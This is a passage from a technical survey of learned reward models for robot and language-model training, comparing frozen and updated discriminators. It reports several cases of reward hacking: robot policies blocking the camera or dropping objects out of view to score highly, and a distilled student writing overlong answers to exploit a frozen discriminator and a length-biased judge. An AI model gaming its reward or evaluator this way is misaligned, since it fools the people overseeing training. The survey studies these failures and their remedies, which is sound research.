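Discarding high-scoring states could also prevent the discriminator from learning to reject an exploit, because states that fool it score highly too and the rule may remove them from the negatives. If the policy spends less than 75% of its time in such states, the rule might remove all of them. When the policy rarely succeeds, the rule mostly discards near misses, which are the most informative failures.

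### Results in the grid world

The main task had 990 possible instructions about how blocks, or the agent itself, should be placed. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote a true reward for this task to compare AGILE with ordinary reinforcement learning. AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes and learned faster than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 99.9% when its network also had to predict upcoming rewards.

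Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the discriminator's early mistakes helped the policy learn faster from the learned reward than from the true one. In the first 20 million steps, the discriminator had a false positive rate of 20–50%, so the policy got some reward for states that were not quite right, and the standard for reward rose as the discriminator improved. With the best setting, the discriminator eventually agreed with the true reward 99.5% of the time, so the discarding rule seems to have left no lasting exploit here. When they discarded fewer negatives, training started faster but got worse after 100–200 million steps.

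AGILE needed about 130,000 examples for its best results, and with 8,000 it succeeded about 60% of the time. When Bahdanau and colleagues held out 10% of the instructions from training, the policy followed these as well as the ones it had trained on. The held-out instructions came from the same small grammar, so they probably tested new combinations of familiar words.

They also tested whether the reward model could be reused. After training, they made red squares immovable, and success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and used it to train the policy further, which raised success to 69.3%. This recovered a little over a third of the loss, even though almost all of the instructions could still be followed.

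In a second task, the instructions named arrangements such as a circle or a snake, in any position or orientation. There were 36 instructions and about 390 million correct states, and AGILE trained on 100,000 of those states. Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately wrote no reward function and judged 200 final states by eye. They found 58% of these correct. The success rate was 92% with four blocks on the grid, but only 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

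### Exploiting a fixed success classifier

A simpler approach is to train a classifier once, on successful and unsuccessful states, and use its output as the reward. The unsuccessful states are hard to choose. If they come from a policy that moves at random, they cover only a small part of the states a trained policy can reach. Outside that part, the classifier's output is unreliable, and reinforcement learning will find states where it is wrongly high.

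Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, compared a fixed classifier of this kind with one that they kept retraining on the policy's latest states as negatives. Their method, VICE, uses the discriminator from AIRL but needs only examples of success. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs, so lower is better:

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
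|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant crawling to a goal | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended up further from its goal than the three metres at which it started. The maze results vary too much between runs to show a clear difference between the two classifiers. On the other two tasks, VICE also did better than a true signal that is 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it, probably because the classifier's output rises as the policy gets closer, while the true signal stays at 0 until the policy reaches the region.

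VICE treats success as an event that has some probability at each step, and the designer has to specify when it should happen, such as at every step or at least once. For example, one policy might have a 50% chance of success at each of three steps, while another has a 90% chance at one step and 10% at the other two. The first is more likely to succeed at every step (12.5% against 0.9%), but the second is more likely to succeed at least once (92% against 88%). "At least once" is the natural choice for reaching a goal, and "at every step" for keeping a balance. When Fu and colleagues had a simulated arm throw a block at a target, the "at least once" version brought the block closer at its nearest point, although the average distance was about the same.

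Choosing the success examples is also less neutral than it looks. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021), Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov point out that VICE's reward depends on where the examples came from. By Bayes' rule, the ratio that the classifier estimates is

p(s | success) / q(s) = p(success | s) × u(s) / (p(success) × q(s))

where q(s) is how often the negatives include state s, and u(s) is how often s occurs in the situations from which the user took the examples. The ratio reflects only the chance of success if u and q are the same. If 90% of a user's photographs show a book in the left-hand slot of a shelf and 10% show it in the right-hand slot, the ratio for the left is nine times higher when the policy uses both equally, although either slot would do.

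### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

VICE needed hundreds or thousands of examples and millions of steps of practice, which is too much for most real robots. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) reduced both in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. They reused experience from a replay buffer, and at regular intervals the robot showed a person one camera image to label as a success or failure.

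The robot asks a person about the state with the highest predicted chance of success among those visited since the last question. Singh and colleagues also tried asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, but this worked less well. An exploit is a failure that scores highly, so a person's answer is most likely to expose one among the highest-scoring states. AGILE discards its highest-scoring states on the assumption that they include successes.

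They tried the questions and the policy's negatives separately and together on a real robot arm, with 80 success images per task. The robot practised for between 90 minutes and about four hours and asked 25 to 75 questions. The table gives success rates over ten trials:

| Task | Questions and policy negatives | Questions only | Policy negatives only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
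| Draping a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Placing a book on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fixed classifier failed every time. Updating the discriminator with the policy's states as negatives was enough by itself for the cloth task but not for the mug task.

The answers have different effects in the two methods that use questions. In the method that doesn't use the policy's states as negatives, a "no" removes a false success. In the combined method, every visited state is already a negative, so only a "yes" changes the data, by adding the state to the success examples. The person therefore mainly corrects successes that the method has labelled as failures.

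A confirmed success also stays in the replay buffer as a negative, but this has little effect. If it appears once among 81 success images and once among 10,000 stored states, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of images from each set gives it a success probability of 0.99. The questions also provided the classifier with examples produced by the robot itself, which may have been more varied than the original 80.

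### Treating the policy's behaviour as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, correct the labels without asking a person. They argue that the policy's states are an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives, and that labelling them all as negative is a deeper cause of discriminators relying on irrelevant visual cues.

Their correction comes from a branch of statistics called positive-unlabelled learning. Let η be the share of successes among the policy's states. If the policy's successes look like the demonstrations, the classifier's average loss on failures can be worked out without knowing which states they are:

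(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on all policy states − η × loss on demonstrations

Each loss here is the cost of labelling a state "failure", and the subtraction cancels the part that comes from successes. An ordinary discriminator gives a success 0.67 if half of the policy's states are successes, and 0.50 if all of them are. In the half-success case, setting η correctly to 0.5 makes the cancellation exact, and the ideal output for a success is 1.

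η should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. If 80% of the policy's states are successes and η is still 0.5, some successes are still counted as negatives, and the discriminator's output for successes falls to 0.63. If only 20% are successes, the formula subtracts too much, and the estimated loss on failures can become negative, which is impossible for a real loss. Xu and Denil therefore stop the estimate from falling below a small limit. The method also assumes that the policy's successes look like the demonstrations. If the policy builds its line only on the left, that line scores 0.50 even when η is 0.5 and the true success share is 50%, which is no better than the score from an ordinary discriminator.

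They tested the method with full demonstrations from a trained expert, although the discriminator received only images of the states. On a simple walking task, it did no better than GAIL. On a task where a robot arm lifts a toy banana, it almost matched the expert and learned much faster than GAIL. On block stacking, it did far better than GAIL but fell short of the expert. On the lifting task, GAIL's scores for new demonstrations fell during training, while the corrected discriminator continued to recognise them. A low η made this discriminator label everything a failure and a high η made it label everything a success, so the designer has to find a good value by trial. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same formula to a fixed collection of recordings and sets η to 0.5 throughout.

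Xu and Denil also used an updated discriminator to protect a frozen reward model. They trained the reward model on states labelled with the true reward, and policies soon exploited it. The walker held a walking pose without moving. The arm dropped the banana while its gripper was out of the camera's view and still got a high reward. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of the blocks.

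Their remedy was a discriminator that compared the policy's states with those in the reward model's training data and set the reward to zero for unfamiliar states. With the positive-unlabelled correction, policies did about as well on lifting as those trained on the true reward, and learned to stack successfully. Without it, the discriminator came to reject too many states, and performance on both tasks eventually declined. This is good evidence that updating can prevent exploits, but only if the discriminator doesn't also reject good behaviour.

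### Deceptive rewards

A discriminator can label every state correctly and still lead the policy away from the goal. *Learning from Guided Play* (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2023) shows this with a small model of stacking one block on another. The correct route is to reach the first block, grasp it, lift it, move above the second block and stay there. A shortcut goes straight to the second block with an empty gripper. A perfect discriminator gives a reward of 1 for each step that appears in the demonstration and −1 for every other step.

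The table gives total rewards over five steps. The third column extends their example to a case where the discriminator has only the final step of the demonstration:

| Route | Full demonstration | Final step only | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct route | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Reach the first block, drop it, take the shortcut | −1 | −3 | −4 |

With the full demonstration, the correct route has the highest total, but the policy may never find it. In their example, the policy happens to take the shortcut first and earns 3. It then tries the correct route twice, fails both times and earns −1. After these three attempts it values the shortcut at 0.49 and the first correct step at 0.13, so it goes back to the shortcut. Ablett and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a simulated robot arm, which learned to hover over the second block and avoid the first.

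With only the final step, the shortcut has the highest total, because the model's final state doesn't record whether the gripper brought a block. Examples that showed the stacked block would remove this exploit. But reaching and grasping would still earn nothing, so the policy would get little help until it stacked the blocks by chance.

In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) say that deceptive rewards are a worse problem when the only examples are success states. They didn't isolate this effect in an experiment, but they found that a method with no discriminator worked better than one with a learned discriminator. The simpler method gives a reward of 1 for the example states and 0 for everything the policy does, and uses the policy's value estimates to spread that reward back to earlier states.

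They added practice on auxiliary tasks, as in their earlier work, but used success examples instead of demonstrations. They also added a penalty for valuing any state more highly than the success examples. Without the penalty, the extra practice inflated the values of unfamiliar states, such as grasping both blocks at once, and the policy pursued those states instead of the goal. A policy can therefore exploit errors in the value estimates even when there is no reward model.

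With 50 examples per task, the full method learned to open a real drawer in about 100 minutes and a real door in about 200 minutes. The simpler method learned neither task. On two hard simulated tasks, adding full demonstrations to the examples lowered the best performance, probably because the policy then received as much reward for staying in an intermediate state as for finishing.

### Using the outcome of each episode

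The labelling problem disappears if a person or program can tell whether each episode succeeded. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a discriminator to separate steps in successful episodes from steps in failed ones. The policy earns 1 for success plus a limited multiple of the discriminator's log-odds at each step. The policy's new successes are added to the positive examples, so they never count as failures. Tsao and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, the extra reward doesn't change which policies are best.

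They compared this with a version of GAIL that also received the success reward but kept its first successes as fixed positives and used all later episodes as negatives. Their own method learned faster and usually reached a higher success rate on simulated kitchen tasks. In another test, they put successful episodes among the negatives, and the policy learned more slowly the more they added. But the method did no better than ordinary GAIL when it had 200 demonstrations and the policy started with no successes. The two discriminators train on nearly the same data when the policy mostly fails, so correcting the labels should matter more later in training. On a real robot arm, with a person signalling success, the method reached a success rate of over 80% on three tasks.

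Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, train a reward model on outcomes, without an adversary. The model predicts the chance of eventual success from recent camera images. It learns from the result at the end of each attempt, and at earlier steps from its own prediction one step later. On real robots in unfamiliar conditions, updating the model on the policy's new attempts improved success rates by 15–20% over keeping it fixed. Updating a reward model can therefore help even when it isn't trained to distinguish the policy from a demonstrator.

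### How much the designer still supplied

These tasks were simple, and the designers provided more than examples. GridLU shows the whole world in one small image, and an episode lasts 30 or 45 steps. In most of the AGILE experiments, the network had a separate module for each word, connected according to the grammar of the instruction. A general language network also worked, but reached 97.5% instead of 99.5%. The examples came from programs that could generate correct states, and writing such programs takes much of the knowledge needed to write a reward.

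Each robot task had a single short goal and a fixed workspace. In Singh and colleagues' simulated pushing task, the arm could move only in a flat plane. In their 2024 experiments, Ablett and colleagues gave the policy the objects' positions, which they measured on the real robot with printed markers. They also chose the auxiliary tasks and wrote some useful sequences of them by hand, such as reaching, then grasping, then lifting.

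Success examples also don't show how the policy should do the task. In simulation, Ablett and colleagues trained one policy that learned to throw the hammer in a hammering task and another that opened a door by hitting the handle without grasping it. Both policies scored well, but such movements would probably damage a real robot or its surroundings, so the researchers changed the controls to let the hand move only a short distance at each step.

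## Language-model experiments with frozen and updated discriminators

Researchers tried adversarial training on text soon after it worked on images. An image generator can follow the discriminator's gradient, but a language model can't do so directly because it picks tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't change by small amounts. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) solved this by treating the language model as a policy and using the discriminator's output as its reward, much as Ho and Ermon did for simulated bodies in the same year.

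SeqGAN's discriminator, D, can score only finished text, so SeqGAN completes the sentence several times from each token and averages D's outputs to get that token's reward. The survey *Neural Text Generation* (2018) writes a token's reward as the expected value of D over the current policy's possible completions of the text.

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to conversation. Its discriminator learns to tell human replies from the policy's, like the judge in a Turing test. The trained system wrote better replies than earlier systems on several measures, including how often its replies fooled a classifier.

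### Why adversarial text generation lost ground

Many early papers compared only the quality of the samples. Massimo Caccia and colleagues argued in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) that this is unfair to ordinary language models, whose samples can be improved by lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely but reduces variety. When they compared models across a range of temperatures, ordinary models gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than adversarial ones and were easier to train.

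Adversarial training was also slow. In supervised training, a Transformer, the standard language-model design, can learn from every token of a text at once because the correct preceding tokens are already available. An adversarial method has to generate its text one token at a time before the discriminator can score it. *InitialGAN* (2022) describes an adversarial model that beat supervised training without any pre-training, but identifies this slowness as a major limitation that prevented such methods from being used on large datasets.

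Zhang, Zhang and colleagues returned to the idea with pre-trained models in a small 2023 trial, *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*. They trained two models of 1.4 billion parameters to follow instructions, using another language model as the discriminator. They rated answers to 30 prompts as good (+1), average (0) or bad (−1) and added up the changes from the original model. With 570 demonstrations, the adversarial method raised one model's score by 2 points and the other's by 5. Supervised fine-tuning on 9,314 demonstrations made both models worse, and the best gain with a preference model was 1 point.

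The gain of 5 points is weak evidence because it comes from only 30 prompts and three raters, the methods used different kinds of numerical compression, and an answer could count as good even if it was factually wrong. Zhang and colleagues also saw two familiar failures. In a question-answering test with a smaller model, the discriminator learned so much faster than the policy that the policy stopped improving. When they passed gradients directly through an approximation of the tokens, the policy repeated a single token or wrote nothing.

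### Generative adversarial distillation

By 2025, developers routinely trained language models with reinforcement learning on the models' own samples, so they could add a discriminator to an existing setup. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, does this in a method called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In GAD, the student is the policy and the teacher's answers are the demonstrations. "Black-box" means that the trainer sees only the teacher's text and not the probabilities behind it, as with most commercial models.

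The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score s, which can be any number. For each prompt, it compares the teacher's answer with one of the student's and minimises

−log σ(s(teacher's answer) − s(student's answer))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the teacher's is 2 higher and 2.13 if the student's is 2 higher. Trainers fit preference models with the same loss, except that here the teacher's answer is always the preferred one. Because only the difference matters, the discriminator doesn't have to work out how a good answer to a hard question compares with a good answer to an easy one. With an ordinary classifier's loss, a student of 3 billion parameters (3B) scored 47.9 on the main test, against 48.9 with the pairwise loss.

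Training has two stages:

1. In a warm-up lasting one pass through the data, the student learns from the teacher's answers by supervised fine-tuning, while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart.
2. For two more passes, the student writes eight answers to each prompt and the discriminator scores them. GRPO updates the student, and the discriminator trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's.

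GRPO turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The KL penalty has a weight of only 0.001.

Warming up both the student and the discriminator improved results. On the main test, a 7B student scored 50.8 with the full method and 49.7 without its own warm-up, probably because the discriminator could recognise its answers too easily. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the student scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from supervised fine-tuning alone. Damani and colleagues also give their discriminator a head start of 20 training steps. Pairing the 3B student with a larger 7B discriminator lowered its score by about a point.

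The teacher was GPT-5-Chat and the data came from 200,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Another model, GPT-4o, judged each student's answers against its own, with 50 meaning equal quality. The table gives scores on held-out prompts from the same source, with the average over three other sets of prompts in brackets:

| Student | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
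| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 (46.0) | 47.5 (46.2) | 48.9 (47.9) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 (48.3) | 49.2 (48.3) | 50.8 (50.0) |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 (49.5) | 50.6 (49.1) | 52.1 (51.0) |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 (46.6) | 47.6 (47.4) | 48.1 (48.8) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 (47.6) | 49.7 (48.4) | 50.3 (49.5) |

GAD did best throughout, and its advantage over fine-tuning was usually larger on the unfamiliar prompts. Human raters also preferred its answers more than half the time in almost every comparison. The fine-tuned student's answers shared more short word sequences with the teacher's but got lower scores, so the student seems to have copied the teacher's phrasing more than the quality of its answers.

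The 14B student scored higher than its teacher, which got 51.7 (49.8). A method that only tries to match the teacher shouldn't produce a better model. GAD's answers averaged 439 tokens on the main test, against the teacher's 329, so some of the gain may come from the judge preferring longer answers.

### Freezing the discriminator

Chi and colleagues tested whether updating the discriminator matters. They fine-tuned a student for one pass, trained a discriminator for two passes on that student's answers, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After around 300 steps the student was reward hacking, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When they kept updating the discriminator, they saw no reward hacking over what they describe as thousands of steps.

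The theory predicts this result. The fine-tuned student's answers were about as long as the teacher's, so the frozen discriminator had probably never compared a teacher's answer with a rambling one of 1,300 tokens. It had to extrapolate when scoring such answers and scored them too high, so training pushed the student towards them. An updated discriminator would have received those answers as negatives within a step or so.

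The frozen discriminator was easy to beat. It had seen answers from only one student at one moment in training, whereas people who plan to freeze a reward model normally train it on answers from a variety of models, including bad ones. The KL penalty was also very weak, so little else constrained the student. The test shows that updating is much better than freezing this particular discriminator, but a frozen one might have lasted longer with broader training data or a stronger KL penalty. The problem is still real, since preference models can also fail when a policy optimises them too hard.

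The evidence for stability covers a fairly short period. The run took about 2,400 steps, but a third were warm-up, so the student trained against the discriminator for about 1,600. That is still five times as long as the frozen discriminator lasted.

Chi and colleagues saved a checkpoint of each student every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. This selection doesn't explain the difference between the frozen and updated runs, but it would have removed any checkpoint with length problems, so we can't rule out such problems from the scores in the table.

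Even after this selection, all five GAD students wrote answers 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's on the main test. Chi and colleagues say that GAD keeps the length the student had before training. That is roughly true on one of the other sets of prompts, but on the main test every student's answers became longer. An updated discriminator can easily detect length, so it should have pushed the answers back towards 329 tokens. It stopped the runaway growth but not this smaller increase.

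### Two other comparisons

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, gave their discriminator only eight numbers about each answer, including its length, its mix of topics, and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it was. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, so anyone can read off what it rewards, which helped them identify a shortcut involving length. During training they refit the discriminator on the policy's recent answers, because one fitted only to the initial policy can keep rewarding features that no longer distinguish the policy's answers from the demonstrations. They warn that a small set of features doesn't prevent reward hacking in general. For example, refitting can't correct an exploit that leaves all eight numbers looking normal.

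Another experiment tested whether learning from demonstrations was better than maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. After supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, a 3B model beat the original in 79.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Further training on the ratings alone lowered this to 73.8%, while further training against the updated discriminator raised it to 85.8%. More of a good quality isn't always better, and a discriminator can learn how much of it the demonstrations contain.

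Unlike the GAD experiment, an older study of booking systems found no advantage in updating. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Imperfect also Deserves Reward*, trained policies to help a simulated user book things like trains and hotels. The policy chose actions such as "ask for the day" and didn't write any text. All the results below use PPO and average ten runs:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
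| Fixed discriminator, average of three scores | 87.9% |
| Hand-written reward only | 86.1% |
| GAIL, updated | 83.2% |
| Fixed discriminator, scores combined by multiplication | 80.6% |
| AIRL, updated | 79.3% |

The best fixed discriminator beat both updated ones, but how it combined its scores mattered more than whether it was fixed. The fixed discriminators also only supplemented the hand-written reward for completing the booking. A policy that exploited the discriminator and failed the user would have lost that reward. In GAD, only the weak KL penalty discourages the policy from exploiting the discriminator.

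Hou and colleagues think adversarial training did badly because the policy and the discriminator each learn from a moving target.

### Keeping old answers as negatives

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tried to slow the target down. They proved that the ideal score under GAD's pairwise loss is

s(x, y) = log(p(y | x) / q(y | x)) + c(x)

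where p is the teacher's probability of the answer, q is its probability among the negatives, and c(x) is a constant for each prompt. This is the log density ratio again. In ordinary GAD all the negatives come from the current student, so q changes with every update, and the ideal score changes too.

The discriminator can also forget. Suppose a student tends to invent facts, and an update makes it refuse to answer instead. The new negatives are all refusals, so the discriminator is no longer trained to reject invented facts. Its score for them may rise until the student starts inventing facts again.

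Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each with its prompt, teacher's answer and student's answer. Once the pool is large enough, half of every discriminator batch comes from it. The old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator does no extra training, and the student still learns only from its own fresh answers. Cai and colleagues also replay old answers to their critic, as do Damani and colleagues, but Ma and colleagues isolate the effect of replay.

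Their worked example has the same numbers as the poet. The teacher writes rhymed poems 80% of the time and the student 20%. With only fresh negatives, the ideal score for a rhymed poem is higher than for an unrhymed one by

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

Now suppose that half of the poems in the pool rhyme. The mixed negatives are 35% rhymed and 65% unrhymed, and the gap falls to

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = log 7.43 ≈ 2.01

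The discriminator still prefers rhyme, but reacts less to the student's latest shift.

This smaller gap alone wouldn't change the student's training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group with only two kinds of poem, a gap of 2.01 gives the same advantages as a gap of 2.77. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the pool affects the student only if it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which needs at least three kinds of answer. In a test on fixed groups of eight answers, discriminators trained with and without the pool ranked the answers similarly but not identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.80.

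The pool has the same drawback as the replay buffer that Kostrikov and colleagues used, because the reward can still favour rhyme after the student matches the teacher. With the same pool, the gap at that point would be 0.77 instead of zero, and GRPO would scale this mistaken signal up to full size. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate if it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds, but they assume this condition without measuring whether it holds.

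The experiments used a 7B Qwen student and an 8B Llama student, the same GPT-5-Chat answers as GAD, three judges and four prompt sets. Averaged over the prompt sets, the method scored between 1.0 and 2.0 points higher than GAD. It scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, although these overlap too much to count as 24 separate tests. Each method had three training runs per student. GAD did less well here than in its original paper, and one judge gave the Qwen student 42.6 with GAD and 42.5 with supervised fine-tuning.

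The discriminator also became steadier. At each of 748 updates, Ma and colleagues measured how often it scored the teacher's answer above a fresh one from the student. This accuracy fell below 50%, the level of random guessing, six times with GAD and once with the pool. The lowest accuracy was 41% with GAD and 46% with the pool. These counts come from a single run of each method, so the difference could partly be luck.

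Average discriminator accuracy was about 90% with either method. It would have been 50% if the student had matched the teacher. Training therefore stopped far from the solution of the game, so we can conclude little about these students from guarantees that apply only at that solution.

The pool also covers only about 16 updates, so the discriminator could still forget an exploit that disappears for longer than that.

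### Equal scores within a group

GAD's pairwise loss compares the student's answers with the teacher's, whereas GRPO compares the student's answers with each other. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that the loss can make GRPO's comparisons less reliable.

Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student has written two answers. If both score 0, the average loss is 0.127. If one scores 1 and the other −1, their average score is still 0, but the average loss rises to 0.181. The loss curve bends upwards, so raising one score adds more loss than lowering the other removes. For any fixed average score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers have the same score, even if some answers are much better than others.

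This seems to contradict the formula from Ma and colleagues, in which the ideal scores differ. The formula assumes that the teacher could have written any of the answers, so a student's answer that resembles the teacher's should score higher. But the training data contains only one answer from the teacher for each prompt. If the discriminator can always recognise that answer, training does little to make it rank the others.

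Small differences in score are a problem because GRPO scales them up. Two answers with scores of 1.00 and 1.02 get advantages of −1 and +1, just as they would with scores of 1 and 3. Errors of 0.02 in the discriminator's scores could therefore reverse the order, and training would push the student toward the worse answer as strongly as if the scores were far apart.

Cui and colleagues counted how often this happened with a 3B student. In about 8.5% of GAD's groups, the spread of scores was less than 15% of the spread across all answers at that step. The share hardly changed over 1,500 training steps. In another test, doubling the number of answers per group reduced the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

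Their remedy has two parts. The first is a penalty added to the discriminator's loss when the scores in a group are too close together or unevenly spaced. To compute it, they sort the group's eight scores and compare them with eight targets taken from a bell curve centred on the group's average. The targets lie 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above and below that average. The penalty is the average squared distance between the scores and their targets, multiplied by 0.01.

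The other part changes the rewards before GRPO uses them. It standardises the scores within each group, then raises their absolute values to the power 1.5 and keeps their signs. A standardised score of 0.5 becomes 0.35 and one of 2 becomes 2.83, so scores far from the group average stand out more, while the order stays the same.

The penalty on the discriminator requires the scores to differ but gives no information about which answer should score higher. If all eight answers are equally good, it pushes the discriminator to invent a ranking. That makes the results on actual tasks more important than the improved spread. The judge here was Qwen2.5-72B, and the table gives scores on held-out chat prompts:

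| Student | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 47.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45.4 | 46.1 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 46.0 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 43.0 | 42.6 | 44.7 |

The penalty and the change to the rewards work best together. For the 3B Qwen student, the penalty alone lowered the score to 47.5 after one pass of adversarial training but raised it to 49.6 after two. The change to the rewards alone gave a score of 48.9 after one pass. Using both adds about 0.1% to the training time.

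Results on automatically checked tests agree with the judge's. The 1.5B Qwen student solved 46.4% of a set of mathematics problems before training on the chat data. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 39.8% and GAD to 44.0%, while the new method raised it to 49.6%. The 3B student followed 71.0% of prompts with checkable instructions under the new method, compared with 68.4% under GAD. Cui and colleagues repeated the judging with five random seeds but kept the students' answers fixed, so this doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

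The remedy also removed most of GAD's extra length. The 1.5B student averaged 396 tokens with GAD and 336 with the remedy, close to the teacher's 329. The 3B student averaged 438 and 328, but the GAD figure is identical to the one Chi and colleagues published, so it may not come from a new run. For both students the shorter answers got higher scores, so answers don't need to be long to score well with this judge. The results also suggest that some of GAD's drift came from noisy comparisons within groups, which updating the discriminator didn't fix.

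### Doing without the discriminator

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, argue that distillation doesn't need an updated discriminator. Before any training, they collect one answer per prompt from the student and pair it with the teacher's answer. After a short warm-up on the teacher's answers, they train the student on these fixed pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

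With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and four student models of 3B to 14B parameters, this method matched or beat the best earlier methods in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test. It trained ten times faster than GAD and used 27% less peak memory.

This is consistent with the result from the frozen discriminator. In that experiment, the student found the exploit by repeatedly writing new answers and searching for ones that scored highly. In SODA, the student never receives a score for a new answer, so it can't search this way. The drawback is that the student gets no correction for bad habits it picks up during training. Chen and colleagues say the signal from the old answers is most useful early on and weakens as the student changes.

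SODA also relies on the teacher's answer nearly always being better than the untrained student's. That is reasonable for a 3B student, but less so for the 14B Qwen model, which scored 50.0 in GAD's main test before any training, compared with the teacher's 51.7. When the student's answer is better, DPO trains the student to favour the worse answer. GAD's discriminator has the same bias, because it always treats the teacher's answer as preferred.

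## Language-model experiments with expert and human answers

In the distillation experiments, copying the teacher's text was always an alternative to adversarial training. Copying is less useful when the model has to reason but the demonstrations contain only answers. Cai and colleagues designed Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO) for this case.

### A critic that can declare a tie

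RARO's critic reads an expert answer and a policy answer together, because a critic that reads one at a time ends up guessing once the policy is good, which makes the reward very noisy. It reasons about the pair, then either picks the answer it attributes to the expert or declares a tie. The rewards on the mathematical tasks are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
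| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic's average reward for picking an answer equals its chance of being right, so a tie gives it a higher average reward whenever that chance is below 55%. For the policy, a tie gives a fixed reward of 0.6 instead of an equal chance of 0 or 1.

The policy's and critic's rewards add up to 1.15 after a tie and to 1 otherwise, so both can gain from ties. A critic could therefore always declare a tie and get 0.55 regardless of its input. The policy would then get 0.6 whatever it writes, leaving GRPO with no reward differences to learn from.

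One language model acts as both policy and critic under different prompts, which saves memory. Half of the critic's pairs come from the current round and half from a store of all the policy's past answers. Cai and colleagues also omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnified tiny score differences in GAD.

### Arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems

The first test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. The second was DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 harder mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems, in percent, for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes:

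| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Reward for making the expert's answer likely | 2.2 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| Verifiable reward | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The third method rewards the policy based on the probability it assigns to the expert's answer after reasoning. RARO did better than both this method and fine-tuning in every column, and on Countdown it came within 3.3 points of training with a verifiable reward.

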